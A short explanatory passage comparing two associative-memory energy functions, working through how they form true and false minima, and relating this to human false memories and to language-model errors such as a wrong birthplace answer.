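where x is the current state, the m_i are the stored memories, and a larger β makes the pull of each memory narrower. Suppose two memories lie at −1 and 1 on a line. With β = 4, the network settles very close to one of them, at about −0.999 or 0.999. With β = 0.5, the two valleys merge and the network always settles at 0. It has gained a false memory and can no longer retrieve either true one.

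Hoover and colleagues propose a different function, in which each memory's pull stops completely at a certain distance:

E(x) = −(1/β) log(ε + Σ max(0, 1 − (β/2)‖x − m_i‖²))

The small constant ε keeps the energy finite where no memory has any pull. With β = 1, the same two memories now produce three equally deep minima, two at the true memories (−1 and 1) and one at a false memory (0). Psychologists have debated whether a false detail from misleading information blends with the original or coexists with it, and these two functions give precise versions of those ideas.

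The argument is somewhat relevant to language models because retrieval with the first function weights the stored memories by a softmax, as attention does. However, Hoover and colleagues tested their function on images, presented the extra minima as a form of creativity, and didn't study false statements. A language model also processes its input through a fixed series of layers instead of continuing until it reaches a minimum.

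Merging explains the false memory of "sleep" better than it explains the answer "Chicago". When many memories merge, the new minimum lies at their average, and a critical lure such as "sleep" tends to lie close to the average of its list. Chicago is a real place that the model has learned about separately, not an average of Honolulu and some other city. Giving it as Obama's birthplace therefore means retrieving the wrong memory, which can happen without any merging.
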